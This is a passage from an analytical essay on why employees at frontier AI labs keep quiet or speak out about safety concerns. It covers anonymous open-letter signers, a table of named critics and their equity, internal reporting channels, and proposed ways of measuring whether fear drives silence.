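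The comparison is imperfect, though. Five people are too few to support a percentage, and the February signers may have been more afraid of the government than of Google. Nearly a quarter of the July signers also hid their names when they had little reason to fear their managers, so people must have other motives for anonymity, such as avoiding online abuse. Some signers may not even have meant to hide their names. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that one OpenAI employee, known online as roon, said he had signed with his real name but the organisers thought his pseudonym was "cooler".

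### The anonymous accounts of November

In November 2026, sources told Mills that many staff doubted their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Some of these sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

Many of these people's fears had already been voiced publicly. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Sam Altman had praised a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits. An employee who only thought AI was moving too fast could have said so under their own name, alongside prominent people in the industry.

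Sources in the article went further, describing how unreleased models had behaved in internal tests, which their employers would regard as confidential. Several employees also said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Confidentiality rules are enough to explain why someone would describe a secret test anonymously, but not why she would criticise her bosses anonymously, since an opinion about an executive reveals no secret. Fear of retaliation explains that better, though some may have wanted to avoid a row with people they see every day.

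### Known critics

The table sorts well-known critics by when they spoke out and what is known about their equity. It includes groups whose members have not given their names.

| Critic | When they spoke | Equity at the time | Named or anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | To the board while employed; publicly after his dismissal | Just short of his vesting cliff when dismissed | Named |
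| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | To Altman while employed; publicly after resigning | Vested, but he expected to lose it | Named |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | On resigning | Not public | Named |
| Four OpenAI signers of the 2024 letter | While employed | Not public | Anonymous |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | On resigning | Not public | Named |
| Two OpenAI employees worried about monitoring | To executives while employed | Not public | Not publicly named |
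| Leo Gao, OpenAI | While employed, about the race between labs | Not public | Named |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | On resigning | No Anthropic shares vested; held OpenAI equity | Named |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | While employed | Not public | Named |
| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, OpenAI | About safety while employed; about OpenAI's conduct after their dismissal | Not public | Named |
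| Sofia Liguori, Google DeepMind | To colleagues while employed; to the press after resigning | Not public | Named |
| Mills's sources | Some while employed | Not public | Anonymous |

Most of the named critics publicly attacked their employer only after leaving. Gao, who stayed, wrote about the whole industry. The clearest exception is Hubinger, who said while working at Anthropic that the company had no plan yet. But his September post about the speed of development quoted an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, so he was not defying the company on that point.

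The table can't show whether vesting affects when people speak, because some details about equity are public for only three people, Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Coxon. Those details came out because giving up money was part of each story. A researcher who waited for her shares to vest before criticising her lab would have no reason to mention the vesting date.

Lists of critics leave out the most important people. They cannot include employees who saw a danger and told nobody, and few include those who told a manager and got the problem fixed. They also omit anyone who has reported confidentially to California's attorney general under SB 53, staff who left quietly, and contractors whose work brings them close to a model. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, lost his place in the programme after taking his worries about the testing to the board. People know about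 his case because he hosts a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, and most contractors don't have a podcast.

### Other reasons for keeping quiet

Lab employees might stay silent because they agree with their company. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, and the results suggest that existential risk is not most researchers' chief worry. The survey covered AI researchers in general, so it is a poor guide to the views of people who see unreleased models. But agreement is surely common at labs too, because people tend to join companies whose plans they like. An employee can also worry about AI in general and still think that her own lab handles it well.

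Lab staff themselves provide better support for the idea that employees stay silent because they doubt the evidence. About half of AIWI's respondents lacked confidence in their judgement of risks, and one comment described the danger of turning minor issues into major crises. Doubt and fear also reinforce each other. If an engineer could lose her job over a mistaken warning, she needs to be much surer before she speaks than if she risked only brief embarrassment.

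Some employees, including many who spoke to Gladstone, think they can do more good by staying where they can influence decisions. The policy changes at OpenAI suggest that they can be right. But this reason for silence is hard to separate from fear of quiet retaliation, because a researcher who criticises the company without resigning loses her influence only if managers stop inviting her to meetings.

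Employees might also be satisfied with internal channels. Koch cites SEC statistics showing that more than 70% of people who went to the agency had first raised their concerns inside their companies. Lab staff probably also try their managers first, and if the manager listens, they have no need to go outside the company. But formal channels can't have satisfied the many respondents who didn't know about them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises the conflict of interest in OpenAI's channel, which ran through the legal team that would defend the company in a dispute. In 2025 Koch knew of no frontier lab that told even its own staff how many reports it received or what became of them, so satisfied employees could be common without anyone knowing.

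Finally, an employee may keep her company's secrets because she promised to and thinks companies are entitled to have some. She might do so even if nobody would find out that she had broken the promise. Much of the public criticism in 2026 fits this explanation, since staff attacked the speed of the race but revealed few details of their own models. But it also fits a fear of being dismissed specifically for sharing details, which is what OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed in October of doing.

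Better data could help to separate these explanations. The table lists an observation that would favour each one.

| Reason for silence | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Fear | Staff raise more concerns after their equity vests or they get a green card, though nothing about the danger has changed |
| Agreement with the company | Anonymous votes on whether a model is safe come out much like named ones |
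| Doubt about the evidence | Staff report more once an expert has confirmed a result, though their jobs are no safer |
| Influence inside | People speak out soon after losing their say in decisions, though they still have a salary and shares to lose |
| Satisfaction with internal channels | Staff use the channels often, return to them and rarely take the same concern outside |
| Ordinary confidentiality | Staff criticise their own company freely using public facts, but protect its secrets even when disclosure would be safe and anonymous |

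A lab might make several of these observations at once, since one person may have three or four reasons for staying silent. It could collect most of this information, but staff would have to trust whoever handled it. The anonymous vote before a launch, described earlier, would be the easiest place to start. If 5% of a testing team objected by name and 40% objected anonymously, the other 35% must have had some reason besides agreement for not objecting openly. They might have been afraid, or they might simply have disliked arguing with friends.

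### Rising dissent and silent majorities

Staff may still be afraid to speak despite the open criticism of 2026, because the number who speak depends on how many are worried as well as on how many are afraid. For example, if 50 employees at a lab had a serious concern in 2024 and fear silenced 40 of them, ten would have spoken. If more alarming models raised the number with such a concern to 400 by 2026, and fear still silenced four in five, 80 would speak and 320 would stay quiet. Both groups would be eight times as large as in 2024.

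Employees may also have become less afraid. Each critic who keeps her job makes speaking look safer to the next one, and letters with hundreds of signatures show people that they aren't alone. If fear silenced only half of the 400, 200 would speak. The number of critics could therefore rise because employees are less afraid or because they are more worried. Telling which would require knowing how many employees had a serious concern each year, and nobody has published that number.

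Employees' silence is also easy to over-interpret. On its first day, the July statement had 533 signatures from Anthropic employees, about a tenth of the company's present workforce. Fear of management is a poor explanation for why the rest hadn't signed, since their chief executive had signed the statement and the company had endorsed it. Presumably some disagreed with it, some hadn't heard of it and some never sign anything. Similarly ordinary reasons could apply to the thousands of lab employees who have never criticised their employers, so they can't all be counted as frightened.

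Most AI lab employees may never have seen anything that called for a warning. Koch thinks that perhaps a few thousand people are in a position to notice the gravest problems, and that the most critical cases may number only in the dozens. If he is right, a handful of public warnings a year might be about as many as we should expect, or far too few.

A better count would begin with a known danger, such as the gap in monitoring that two OpenAI employees reported before the Hugging Face break-in. Other people on the same teams probably knew about it. An independent reviewer could identify everyone who knew, interview them in confidence and ask those who had said nothing why they kept quiet. Some might say they feared for their jobs or shares, and others that they saw no need to repeat what two colleagues had already reported.
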